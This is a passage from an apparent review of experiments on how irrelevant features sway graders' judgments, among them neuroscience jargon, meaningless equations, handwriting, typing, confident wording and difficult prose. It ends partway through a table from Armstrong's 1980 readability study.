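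Väth and colleagues repeated the test with biology and biochemistry undergraduates in Göttingen from 2008 to 2022, leaving out two pandemic years. Using the curse-of-knowledge item, each of 887 students rated one version on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 on its own and 0.28 with the neuroscience, while the bad one averaged −0.04 and 0.07. The neuroscience did not make either explanation noticeably more convincing to these students, at least on this item. Results varied a great deal from year to year, and the pattern became stable only after about 400 ratings, which is a reason for caution about the results from the original groups of 22 and 48.

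The second test was a preregistered online study with 430 participants at six levels of expertise, from people without a high-school diploma to postdoctoral researchers, lecturers and professors in neuroscience and related fields. Each participant rated up to four explanations on a scale from −3 to 3. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings among people with less expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise increased (p < 0.001).

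According to the published coefficients, the neuroscience multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 2.7 for people without a high-school diploma, more than the factor of 2.0 for a good explanation over a bad one. The effect fell with expertise and reached zero somewhere between a science degree and a neuroscience doctorate. For the most expert group the factor was about 0.6, so the neuroscience lowered ratings. These estimates depend on a model that treats the six levels of expertise as equal steps on a straight line, and they are rough at both ends, where there were only 37 and 51 people.

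The experts in this study were not reliably better than other participants at telling good explanations from bad ones, even though they resisted the embellishment. Some gave the top ratings to explanations that only restated the result. Väth and colleagues suggest that experts overestimate their knowledge. They also cite a 2009 study in which biology professors were less accurate on statements that contradicted basic principles of biology than on statements consistent with those principles. But only 84 participants had a doctorate in neuroscience or a related field, or held a more senior post, so the study could easily have missed a modest advantage.

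A larger sample of experts separated good from bad explanations more sharply. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2019), in *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?*, recruited 580 people with graduate training in philosophy or one of six sciences. The irrelevant material came from a more basic science, such as chemistry in a biological explanation. According to Väth and colleagues, these experts gave the good explanations an average of 1.53 and the bad ones −0.66. In their own online study, where most participants were not experts, the averages were 0.89 and 0.20.

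The effect of added neuroscience on lay people is well established. Väth and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, which covered 60 experiments with 13,800 participants and found the effect to be mild. It was stronger when the same people compared material with and without neuroscience than when separate groups judged each version. Graders who compare two reports are also making a direct comparison, but professionals who know the subject may not respond as lay people did.

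Extra length explains only part of the appeal of irrelevant neuroscience. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, found that longer explanations were more satisfying, and that irrelevant neuroscience had a separate effect on satisfaction. Pictures of brains seem to matter less than words about them. Farah and Hook, in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, reviewed the evidence that brain images are unusually persuasive and found little support for the claim. They note that Weisberg's experiments, which are sometimes cited in its favor, tested only text.

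### A meaningless equation

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics to social science and came to suspect that researchers there admired mathematics they could not follow. For *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he recruited 200 American adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All reported having a postgraduate degree, which for 88% was a master's, and experience reading research reports.

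Each participant rated the quality of the research in two real abstracts on a scale from 0 to 100. One described food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait, and the other described how a criminal record affects job applications. Eriksson added a sentence with an equation for a mathematical model of "sequential effects" to one of the abstracts, chosen at random. He had adapted the sentence from a paper on reaction times, and it was unrelated to either abstract. The table shows how much higher participants rated the abstract with the equation.

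| Field of degree | Average advantage | Standard deviation | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education and other fields | 13.9 | 23.3 | 31 |
| Humanities or social science | 6.6 | 21.2 | 84 |
| Medicine | 3.0 | 16.0 | 16 |
| Mathematics, natural science or technology | −1.3 | 19.2 | 69 |
| All fields | 4.7 | 21.0 | 200 |

The meaningless sentence gave an overall advantage of a little over a fifth of the standard deviation, which is small, but it is surprising that it helped at all. The differences between fields were larger than chance would easily produce (p = .006). The 69 participants from mathematics, science and technology showed no clear effect, with a 95% interval for their average of about −6 to 3 points. Eriksson also reports no effect among medical graduates, but 16 people are too few to show that.

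The experiment has several weaknesses. Participants earned 50 cents for about five minutes and reported their own qualifications. The equation came with an extra sentence, and Eriksson did not test a version with an equally long sentence in plain words, so length could explain some of the gain. Readers might also have reasonably given credit for a mathematical model without trying to work out what it modelled. Eriksson notes that something other than mathematical training could explain the differences between fields. No direct replication seems to have appeared.

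If the result is right, knowing the abstracts' subject did not protect readers. Both abstracts came from the social sciences, yet graduates in the humanities and social sciences favoured the equation, while graduates in mathematics, science and technology did not. Neuroscience experts likewise understood the irrelevant neuroscience they were reading. An expert may need to understand irrelevant material to discount it. The accountant would probably recognise empty tax jargon in the van report, but could still give the report credit for a pointless statistical forecast of fuel prices.

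General experience of reading research did not protect Eriksson's participants either. The equation's advantage was at least as large among those who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

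## Does a document's appearance change how its content is judged?

Teachers tend to give the same essay a lower mark when its handwriting or spelling is poor, even though they usually understand the subject better than the pupil who wrote it. This could be a halo effect. Psychologists first studied the effect in ratings of people, and their experiments help explain why raters seldom notice it.

### Ratings of cadets, lecturers and essay writers

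The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920 after studying how army officers rated the men under them. According to the textbook *Procedures in employment psychology*, one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets for intelligence correlated at 0.58 with his ratings for leadership, 0.51 with physique and 0.64 with character. Thorndike thought correlations like these were too high and too even to reflect the men's real qualities. He concluded that officers thought of each man as generally good or generally poor, and let that opinion influence the separate ratings.

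*Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* tested how far the correlations between people's ratings of different qualities reflect real correlations between those qualities. Participants rated sets of videotapes in which the real correlations varied widely. Their ratings reflected these differences only weakly, and they overestimated the correlations only where the real ones were small. If the same is true of documents, appearance should mislead graders most when it has little to do with accuracy.

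Nisbett and Wilson staged a warm and a cold interview with the same lecturer. In the warm one he said that class discussion stimulated him, and in the cold one he said that he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. Students' average liking for him was 5.48 on an 8-point scale after the warm interview and 3.18 after the cold one. The published test statistics imply that ratings of his looks differed by about 0.9 standard deviations, his mannerisms by 0.75 and his accent by 0.7. Real correlations between traits cannot explain these differences, because both interviews showed the same man.

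The check on these results was weaker than the results themselves. Only 34 students watched the interviews without sound, too few to rule out a small real difference in how he looked or moved. Those students also could not hear whether he softened his accent when he was being friendly.

Most students still denied that their liking for the instructor had affected their ratings when the researchers pressed them. One student had admitted it on the questionnaire, but he turned out to mean that the accent had made him dislike the instructor. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even honest people's assurances of independent judgment deserve suspicion, and they mention that this affects rules such as blind review. An accountant who says that the layout of Report B made no difference may likewise be sincere but wrong.

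A description can have a similar effect. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, experimenters led some students to believe that a lecturer was warm and others that he was cold. Students in the "warm" group rated him as a more effective teacher, and more humorous and humane. Introducing him as a professor of physical education rather than social psychology made no difference. Warmth may help a teacher, though, so the higher rating for effectiveness may have been partly a reasonable inference.

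In 1974, Landy and Sigall had 60 male undergraduates rate a well-written or a poorly written essay on a scale from 1 to 9. Some saw a photograph of an attractive woman who had supposedly written it, some saw one of an unattractive woman, and the rest saw no photograph.

| Essay | Attractive author | No photograph | Unattractive author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well written | 6.7 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Poorly written | 5.2 | 4.7 | 2.7 |

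The students had the whole essay, so they did not need the photograph to judge its quality. Even so, the attractive author scored 0.8 points higher than the unattractive one for the good essay and 2.5 points higher for the poor one. Most of this gap came from lower marks for the unattractive author, since the attractive one scored only slightly higher than an author without a photograph. Only about ten students graded each combination, so the exact averages are unreliable.

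Two experiments published in 1978 only partly confirmed the result. Male judges again rated an attractive female author as more talented, but female judges rated her as slightly less talented, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Attractiveness seemed to have no such effect for male authors. Grading bias of this general kind is better established. A meta-analysis of 20 studies with 1,935 graders covered several kinds of irrelevant information about students, including their ethnic background, looks and earlier work, and found an average effect of g = 0.36.

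### The same essay in neat and untidy versions

*It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) traces research on handwriting back to 1927, when James reported an experiment in which teachers marked four average compositions by high-school seniors, two in good handwriting and two in poor. Two months later, the teachers marked the same compositions with the handwriting quality reversed. The legible versions scored 9 points higher.

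In 1929 Sheppard suggested three ways in which poor handwriting could lower a mark. The teacher may give up partway through and award a low grade, may skip the essay and award whatever the pupil seems to deserve, or may read to the end and think less of the answer. In the first two cases the teacher has not read the whole essay, so the low grade need not involve a halo effect. This could matter for long reports, which a busy grader may not finish.

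Graham and colleagues pooled 17 papers on presentation effects. Most of the experimenters made two versions of a pupil's text with the same content, one with a flaw such as poor handwriting and one without. Teachers, trainee teachers, graduate students or college instructors then scored them. A negative figure in the table means the flawed or typed version scored lower.

| Difference between versions | Experiments | Average effect (d) | 95% interval |
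|---|---|---|---|
| Poor rather than good handwriting, all writers | 9 | −0.76 | −1.05 to −0.50 |
| Poor handwriting, school pupils | 5 | −1.03 | −1.29 to −0.76 |
| Poor handwriting, college students | 4 | −0.39 | −0.75 to −0.04 |
| Spelling errors | 5 | −0.38 | −0.56 to −0.20 |
| Grammar errors | 5 | −0.56 | −0.77 to −0.36 |
| Typed rather than handwritten | 7 | −0.48 | −0.64 to −0.32 |

A teacher who is marking the quality of writing is right to take marks off for spelling and grammar errors. But in four of the five spelling experiments and three of the five grammar experiments, the experimenters asked for the content to be marked. The effects in those three grammar experiments were −0.48, −0.49 and −1.00. These teachers and trainees lowered the mark for what a pupil knew because of how the pupil wrote, which is a bias.

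In the spelling experiments, more errors did not lead to lower marks. The effect was −0.59 with 3% of words misspelled, −0.50 and −0.32 in two experiments with 5%, and 0.03 with 13%. The comparison is rough, because the 13% experiment used a college student's text and the others used school pupils' work. Still, the raters seem to have reacted more to the presence of errors than to their number. This weakens one possible defence of marking down misspelled answers, which is that errors make an answer harder to understand and a teacher can't give credit for an unclear point. If that were the main reason, marks should fall further as errors increase. None of the experiments tested error rates of 1% or 2%, which are more plausible in a professional document.

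It is also uncertain how far these effects would move a paper within a class. Graham and colleagues calculate that spelling errors would move a typical paper from the 50th percentile to somewhere between the 42nd and the 29th. These percentiles may not correspond to class rank, because in many of these experiments a large number of raters scored just one or two texts, so the standard deviation measures how much raters disagreed about the same text. Suppose raters' marks for one essay have a standard deviation of 6 points, while the essays in a class have a standard deviation of 12. An effect of −0.5 is then a loss of 3 points, which is only a quarter of the standard deviation among the essays. The typing experiments used dozens of essays and a few raters, so the standard deviation behind their figure measures how much the essays differed.

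Handwriting made less difference for college students than for school pupils. Graham and colleagues suggest that teachers may expect older students to write less legibly, but acknowledge that teachers might equally expect more polish from them. In one 1972 experiment, legibility influenced raters with neat handwriting but not those with messy handwriting. One explanation is that only tidy people treat untidiness as a sign of carelessness.

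Unlike the participants who rated obscure trivia, these raters could judge the content of a school essay. But few had been trained to score the essays, and they were marking pupils' work rather than documents from their own profession. Experiments with language-edited research papers and chemistry scripts are closer to the situation of experts judging work in their own field.

### Why typed essays got lower marks

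In all seven experiments, typed copies scored lower than the handwritten originals, even though typing is usually more legible than handwriting. The best-known early result came in 1994 from Powers and colleagues, who had expected handwritten answers to score lower. At the time, the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, was preparing to offer a test for new teachers on computer.

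Russell and Tao repeated the comparison in *Effects of Handwriting and Computer-Print on Composition Scores* (2004), using 172 essays by pupils near Boston. They typed out each handwritten essay with all its mistakes, then printed one version in single spacing and another in larger type with double spacing. The raters were nearly all English teachers and had the scoring guidelines for the state writing test. Two raters marked each essay for its ideas and its English, with a maximum total of 20. No rater saw the same essay twice.

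| School grade | Handwritten | Typed, single spacing | Typed, double spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.8 | 12.8 | 13.1 |
| 8 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| 10 | 15.3 | 13.9 | 13.0 |

The typed versions got lower marks than the handwritten ones for ideas as well as for English. In grade 8, the average mark for developing the topic was 9.2 out of 12 for the handwritten essays and 7.9 for the typed ones.

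One explanation for why typed essays score lower than handwritten ones is that they look shorter and so seem to have taken less effort. Powers and colleagues tested this in a follow-up study by double-spacing the typed essays. The gap in scores was smaller, but they had also warned the raters about the problem. Russell and Tao changed only the spacing, and it did not help. In grade 10 the double-spaced essays had the lowest average, although the difference from single spacing could be chance. The warning therefore probably reduced the gap in the earlier study.

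A better explanation is that mistakes are easier to see in type. Russell and Tao asked two readers to mark every error they noticed in 30 essays, half typed and half handwritten. The readers found an average of 8.2 spelling errors in a typed essay and 4.7 in a handwritten one, although the essays had the same errors in both forms. They also marked more passages as confusing in the typed essays (1.06 against 0.25).

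The raters' expectations seem to have mattered too. In interviews, they all said the typed essays were easier to read. None of them had noticed using a different standard, but after hearing about the gap, nearly all the teachers said their own pupils wrote drafts by hand and final versions on computer, so they might have judged the typed essays more harshly. Some also felt closer to the pupils whose handwriting they could see, and one said crossings-out showed that pupils had "really tried hard".

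The raters gave these explanations after learning what the researchers were looking for, so they are weak evidence of how the raters reached their marks. But the raters agreed that typing was easier to read, and typed work still got lower marks, which is hard to reconcile with any simple theory in which ease of reading raises marks.

Russell and Tao (2004), in *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores*, then tried to eliminate the gap between scores for handwritten and typed essays. Eight raters scored 60 grade-8 essays in four formats, and each rater saw every format but never the same essay twice. The handwritten essays averaged 15.30 out of 20 and the typed copies 14.02. Typed copies with the spelling corrected averaged 14.83, so correction closed about 0.8 points of the 1.3-point gap, though a difference of that size could be due to chance in a study this small.

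Typed copies in a typeface that imitates handwriting averaged 15.75, the highest score. Four of the eight raters complained that this typeface was hard to read. One wrote on the score sheet, "my 52-year old eyes can't read 15 papers of script type", and added that the best she or he could do was scan for predictable features. Two other raters said they had tended to mark on general impression. The high scores may therefore mean that raters skimmed and missed errors they would have noticed in a more readable typeface.

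Four other raters had extra training before they scored the same essays. They read about earlier research, compared essays in both formats, and discussed how appearance had affected their scores on four sample essays. Russell and Tao also advised them to keep a mental count of errors and to think about what was influencing them before settling on a mark. The gap disappeared in these raters' scores, which averaged 15.07 for the handwritten essays and 15.22 for the typed ones.

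Three hours of ordinary training on how to use the state's scoring guidelines had not prevented the raters' bias. Graham and colleagues also found that routine training did not remove presentation effects in any of the experiments they reviewed. The extra training looks more promising, but four raters is a very small sample. The evidence that it helped was also clearer for marks on English than for marks on ideas, where the difference between trained and untrained raters could be due to chance.

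Extra training made the marks for the two formats equal, but it is also hard to say that it made them more accurate. Trained raters' marks for typed essays rose to about the level that untrained raters had given handwritten ones. However, the sample essays that showed what each mark should look like were handwritten, so handwriting was the standard from the start. If raters had overlooked errors in those samples too, the lower marks for typed essays might have been fairer.

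Almost every professional document is now typed, so the typing penalty itself matters little for reports, but its causes may still affect how they are judged. A polished layout could lead an accountant to expect finished work and to treat a wrong total as a serious lapse, where the same total in rough notes would seem like something the writer meant to check. If a human consultant's report has spelling errors and a language model's has none, the experiments on content marking suggest that the consultant may lose credit for the analysis as well as for the spelling.

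### A fluent essay that missed the question

A common remedy for halo effects is to have raters score each quality separately with a rubric. *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing* (Rezaei and Lovorn, 2010) tested this with 326 students, mostly in education or business. Many of the education students were already teachers, with an average of two or three years' experience.

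The researchers wrote two answers to a question about the history and effects of economic globalization and how information technology had sped up outsourcing. One answer was fluent and error-free but offered only a broad description that did not fully address any part of the question. The other covered every part and cited sources, but the researchers had inserted 20 errors of structure, spelling and grammar. Each participant graded one answer out of 100, first without a rubric and then with one in which the mechanics of writing counted for only 10 points.

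| Raters | Fluent answer that missed the question | Correct answer with 20 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Education students, no rubric | 79.6 | 72.8 |
| Education students, rubric | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Business students, no rubric | 67.8 | 73.1 |
| Business students, rubric | 58.4 | 59.2 |

The education students preferred the fluent answer by 6.8 points without the rubric and by 9.5 points with it, although they had studied assessment and should have been hard to fool. The gap was about 0.65 standard deviations both times, so the rubric made no difference to their preference. The business students slightly preferred the correct answer without the rubric, but rated the two almost the same with it. The rubric also increased disagreement, raising the standard deviation of the marks from about 10–13 points to 14–15.

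The marks for citing sources look most like a halo effect. The fluent answer cited nothing, yet raters gave it an average of 8.7 out of 15 for citation, compared with 9.3 for the correct answer, which did cite sources. Raters could have seen on the page that the citations were missing. However, the question had not asked for citations, and some raters may have thought it unfair to take off all the marks.

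Several participants defended their low marks for the correct answer by saying that the writer had not taken the time, or perhaps cared enough, to check the spelling. They treated spelling mistakes as evidence of the writer's effort, and then graded the effort. That inference is reasonable when a student could have used a spelling checker, but spelling mistakes are weaker evidence of whether the student understood globalization.

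This experiment is weaker evidence than the comparisons of one text in two forms, because the two answers differed in content as well as in correctness of language. Rezaei and Lovorn wrote both answers and decided which was better, and a rater could reasonably have disagreed. The participants also had no special training with this rubric, and their second mark may have stayed close to their first.

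Another problem is that the figures for separate categories include 287 ratings of the fluent answer, although the two groups that graded it had only 156 members. The published averages imply that the other 131 ratings averaged about 75, well above the 58 and 68 in the table. The fluent answer's high marks for content (18.2 out of 25 for answering the question, against 16.1 for the correct answer) may therefore exaggerate its advantage. The preference among education students does not depend on these extra ratings.

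Rezaei and Lovorn also point out that their case was extreme, because students who know their subject usually write better than those who don't. They expected the opposite pattern mainly among students writing in a second language.

### Websites, brain images and charts

Handwriting and spelling are very different from the headings, colours and charts that distinguish one professional report from another. Research on visual design is more relevant, but fewer of its findings have held up when researchers tried to replicate them.

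In 2002, B. J. Fogg and colleagues at Stanford University asked more than 2,600 people to compare pairs of live websites on the same subject and explain which was more credible. Appearance came up in about 46% of the comments, more often than any other topic. In a companion study, 15 experts in health or finance assessed sites in their own fields. They mentioned appearance much less often than consumers did and paid more attention to the information and its source.

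This is one of the few direct comparisons between lay judges and domain experts, and it suggests that experts are less impressed by design. But it relies on people's own accounts of their reasons, which the students in Nisbett and Wilson's study got wrong. Experts may also be embarrassed to admit that a website's colours mattered. The real websites also differed in much more than design, and good design may go with a well-funded and careful publisher.

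Some experiments test the effect of appearance by changing the pictures in an article while keeping the text the same. McCabe and Castel reported in 2008 that students rated the reasoning in articles about the brain more highly when the text came with a brain image than when it came with a bar chart or no picture. In 2013 Michael and colleagues tried to reproduce one of the results in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, and found that the brain image had little or no influence on whether people agreed with the article's conclusion.

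Replications have also cast doubt on a finding that charts make a text more persuasive. In 2014, Tal and Wansink described a new drug to about 60 people and showed some of them a simple chart that only repeated the text. Of those who saw the chart, 97% believed the drug would work, compared with 68% of the others. Dragicevic and Jansen ran four replications, published in 2018, and found no clear sign that a redundant chart persuades people. With about 30 people in each group, the original difference was roughly nine people, so it could have been due to chance.

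These failures concern pictures that add nothing, so they do not count against a chart that lets a reader see a trend in seconds.

None of these experiments used slide decks or professionally typeset reports, and slide decks would be especially hard to test. Experimenters can easily change an essay's handwriting without changing its content. On a slide, the size of a heading or the position of a box shows which point matters most, so rearranging the slide may also change its argument. Experimenters could alter only colours, typefaces and alignment, but that would leave out much of what makes one deck better than another.

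## Do confident or complicated words make a writer seem more competent?

Suppose Report A says that leasing the vans is "probably" cheaper, and Report B, using the same figures, says that it is "clearly" the right choice. Report B's firmer wording adds no information about the vans, but it could be a clue to how much the writer knows, if people who know more write with more certainty.

### Why certainty can be informative

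Thomas and McFadyen, who first proposed the confidence heuristic, described it as a game between two people who want the same outcome but have different information. Pulford and colleagues give the example of two friends choosing between two restaurants. Ava's sister has eaten at both and told her which is better, while Ben knows nothing about either. If Ava sounds surer, Ben is better off following her, even if she gives no reason. Thomas and McFadyen showed mathematically that following the more confident person leads to the best joint decision, as long as people express only as much certainty as their knowledge justifies.

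The rule can fail if the two people want different things. A used-car dealer may know far more than the customer, but the dealer's certainty that a car will last five more years is weak evidence that it will. A writer whose work goes into a pairwise comparison also benefits from persuading the grader. In the experiments in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, overconfidence helped advisers sell their advice, and competition with other advisers made them more overconfident.

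The rule can also fail if certainty doesn't follow knowledge, and professional experience doesn't guarantee that it will. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) reports that lawyers were generally overconfident when predicting case outcomes. Their calibration, meaning how well their stated confidence matched their results, did not improve with years of practice. Asking some of them to think of reasons they might fail did not help either.

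### Preferring the surer adviser

Price and Stone's *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004) tested whether people prefer confident sources. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), both advisers called the same number of the 24 stocks correctly, yet two thirds of the students would have hired the overconfident one. Students also tended to think this adviser knew more and had been right more often.

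The overconfident adviser's forecasts were worse. Suppose both advisers call 18 of the 24 stocks correctly, one always with 75% confidence and the other always with 95%. A common way to score forecasts is to average the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower scores are better. The first adviser scores (18 × 0.25² + 6 × 0.75²) / 24 = 0.19. The second scores (18 × 0.05² + 6 × 0.95²) / 24 = 0.23, because the higher confidence adds much more to the squared gap on each wrong call than it removes on each correct one.

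Pulford and colleagues studied pairs of students who could talk to each other. In their first experiment, 56 students tried to pick a suspect from nine photographs. One partner had a good computer-made likeness of the suspect, and the other had a poor one. Each earned 40p if both chose the right face, 20p if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they disagreed. In a pilot study, people working alone picked the right face 73% of the time with a good likeness and 7% with a poor one. At those rates, partners would each earn about 35p per round if they always followed the better-informed one, and about 21p if they always followed the other.

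The better-informed partners were more confident, and they persuaded the other person in 61% of rounds, while the less-informed partners did so in 32%. When 82 students judged the sizes of simple shapes instead, the figures were 86% and 8%. A third experiment, with 78 students, gave almost the same result whether the partners talked face to face or sent instant messages, so the effect doesn't seem to require tone of voice or body language.

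These experiments are weaker evidence about wording than the percentages suggest. The researchers varied how good each partner's evidence was, not how sure the partner sounded, so a student with a good likeness could describe it as well as sound sure. In the shape task, the partner with weak evidence had almost no reason to prefer either answer, and so no reason to resist. Partners who suggested an answer first also tended to be more persuasive (r was about 0.4), and the better-informed partner did this 73% of the time. A reader comparing two finished reports doesn't have that cue.

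*Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion* (Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2024) repeated an experiment by Karmarkar and Tormala (2010) in which a restaurant recommendation came from an expert or a non-expert who sounded either certain or uncertain. The original study reported that experts persuade people better by admitting uncertainty. The replication, with 1,018 participants, did not support that. Certainty made the recommendation slightly more persuasive overall (d = 0.18). At that size, a random participant who saw the certain version would be more persuaded than one who saw the uncertain version about 55% of the time. For experts alone, the effect was larger (d = 0.28).

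### When the confident source turns out to be wrong

People trust a confident source less once they see it make mistakes. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues showed this with accounts of court witnesses in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants in one experiment found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than an unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident witness more credible.

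MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain the reversal by proposing that people assume a source is well calibrated until they have evidence about it. A witness's mistake contradicts that assumption only if the witness was sure. Young children seem not to judge sources by their calibration. In the experiments in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children aged five and six took account of confidence and accuracy separately, but only adults marked down sources whose confidence didn't match their accuracy.

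In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) varied advisers' confidence and accuracy independently. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. An adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body picture then suggested a ten-pound range, and participants could revise their estimates. Confident advisers said they were about 95% sure, and unconfident ones about 30%. In the first five rounds, half the advisers were always right and half always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time. The table shows how participants rated the advisers' credibility on a 5-point scale, in this study and in a later one with the same kind of feedback.

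| Adviser | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Unconfident and right | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Unconfident and wrong | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Confident and wrong | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Accuracy mattered far more than confidence. Confidence made inaccurate advisers look worse, and it reliably helped accurate advisers only in the first study. It had no clear effect on how far participants moved their estimates towards the advice.

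### Checking takes effort

In the second study, which had 377 participants, some people received no feedback. They rated the credibility of confident advisers at 3.54 on average and unconfident ones at 3.20, whether or not the advice was right. Both ratings were below the 4.41 given to a confident adviser whom people knew to be right. The gap in influence was larger. Participants moved 93% of the way from their own estimate to a confident adviser's, and 60% of the way to an unconfident one's.

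A third group could buy feedback for one lottery ticket, when the most they could earn on a photograph was two. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever bought any, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. Over five photographs, people with a confident adviser bought feedback 0.63 times on average, and people with an unconfident one 1.58 times. Among people who never paid, a confident adviser moved estimates 83% of the way and an unconfident one 42%. Among those who paid, there was no difference (67% and 68%). Since people chose whether to buy, the buyers may have been more careful to begin with. But the experimenters assigned the advisers at random, so the adviser's confidence did cause people to check less.

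Confident wording matters for grading because many claims in a professional report can be checked, but checking takes time. An accountant can confirm a tax rate in a minute, while rebuilding a lease calculation may take an hour. A confident tone could make that hour seem unnecessary, and the accountant would then miss any mistake they would have found by checking.

Blinding prevents graders from using a writer's track record to judge whether the writer's confidence is justified. A client who receives monthly reports from the same consultant eventually learns how often the consultant is right when they write "clearly". A blinded grader can judge the writer's reliability only by the mistakes they find in the report itself.

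The figures from the second study give a rough idea of when a confident tone pays. It gained 0.34 points when participants learned nothing and cost 0.59 when they learned that the adviser was wrong. If q is the chance that a grader finds the mistake in a faulty report, the gains and losses balance when

(1 − q) × 0.34 = q × 0.59,

which gives a q of about 0.37. On these figures, a writer with a mistake to hide would benefit from sounding sure unless graders find such mistakes more than about a third of the time. The real threshold is probably higher, because the experiment's advisers were wrong five times in a row, and a single slip in a long report should do less damage to its writer.

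### What hedging does to trust

A writer who admits uncertainty seems to lose little trust, especially if the uncertainty is given as a number. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth experiment on the BBC News website. In the first, participants read a short text containing an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Some also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and others read that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

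Across the four online experiments, the sentence lowered trust in the number by d = 0.55 and trust in its source by d = 0.21. The range lowered them by only 0.15 and 0.03. In the BBC experiment, 1,531 readers saw an article about the unemployment rate, with or without a range around the number. The range made the number seem slightly more uncertain, but it did not reliably reduce trust in the number or in the statisticians.

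Van der Bles and colleagues point out that trusting an uncertain number less is not a bias, because the number is less informative. It would be unfair to trust the writer less for admitting the uncertainty, but the drop in trust in the writer was small. Participants seemed to pay little attention to the amount of uncertainty. Halving or doubling the range, or changing "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot", did not change how uncertain they found the figure. An accountant who works with estimates would probably notice the difference between a saving of £4,000 to £5,000 and one of £500 to £8,500.

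Some readers may even prefer a less confident writer. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This effect disappeared when cues suggested that high certainty was possible. Advisers who made several predictions could also seem more expert by being less confident on average and varying their confidence more. A report that is firm about lease terms but tentative about fuel prices might therefore impress a thoughtful grader more than one that is firm throughout.

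None of these experiments asked professionals to judge work in their own field. Lawyers and physicians appear in this research mainly as people who make confident or cautious statements, so it is uncertain how an expert reader would weigh the word "clearly". However, at least one experiment on difficult prose did use professional judges, and its result seems to conflict with the best-known study of students.

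### Long words and difficult prose

Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, asked 110 Stanford undergraduates whether they had ever used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent, and 86% said yes. He then tested whether complicated language has that effect. In his first experiment, 71 students each read an extract from a personal statement by an applicant for graduate study in English. Some read the original, some a version with a third of the words replaced by longer ones, and some a version with every noun, verb and adjective replaced by its longest equivalent in a thesaurus. The students decided whether to admit the applicant and how sure they were, which gave a score from −7 to 7. The average score fell from 0.67 for the original extracts to −0.17 for the partly replaced version and −2.1 for the fully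 replaced one.

Automatic replacement could have made the extracts clumsy as well as complicated, so Oppenheimer tried other methods. In one experiment, 39 students read the opening of a meditation by Descartes in a simple or a complex translation. They rated the author as more intelligent after reading the simple version, whether they knew it was Descartes (6.5 against 5.6 out of 7) or not (4.7 against 4.0). Knowing the author was Descartes raised ratings about twice as much as the simpler wording did, which is a good argument for blinding. In another experiment, Oppenheimer replaced the many long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones. Students then rated its author as more intelligent (4.80 against 4.26, d = 0.44).

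Oppenheimer attributed these results to fluency. Students also rated an author as less intelligent when the text was in a hard-to-read typeface (4.04 against 4.50). In the last experiment, 27 students read either a normal copy or a faint one from a printer low on toner, which was obviously not the author's fault. Those with the faint copy rated the author as more intelligent (5.0 against 4.0). Oppenheimer thinks they overcorrected for the faint print.

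The results consistently point in the same direction, but the statistical evidence is weaker than that suggests. Oppenheimer reports the main result of the first experiment as significant at the 5% level, but the published test value corresponds to a p-value of about .09. The translation and typeface results reach the 5% level only in a one-sided test, which ignores effects in the opposite direction. Students' ratings of difficulty reliably explained the effect of wording in only one of the three vocabulary experiments.

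Armstrong (1980), in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, expected the opposite result. He took the idea from a 1973 experiment in which an actor, introduced as Dr. Fox, gave a nonsensical lecture on mathematical game theory and medical education. The 55 listeners, who included psychiatrists, psychologists and educators, found it clear and stimulating. They were highly educated, but probably few knew much game theory.

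Armstrong used the conclusions of four management papers, one of them his own. He simplified all four by cutting unnecessary words, choosing easier ones and splitting long sentences, and made two of them harder by doing the reverse. He measured difficulty with the Gunning Fog Index, which estimates the years of schooling that a reader needs:

G = 0.4 × (S + W),

where S is the average number of words in a sentence and W is the percentage of words with three or more syllables. Sentences of 20 words with 15% long words give an index of 14. The simplified passages scored about 8 to 10, the originals 14 to 17 and the harder versions about 21. A group of 32 management professors, most of whom had refereed journal articles, each read one version of every passage and rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7.

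| Passage | Simplified | Original | Made harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cort and Dominguez | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Armstrong | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Kotler and Connor | 3.5 | 3.6 | – |
| Parkan and Warren | 2.9 | 4.6 | – |

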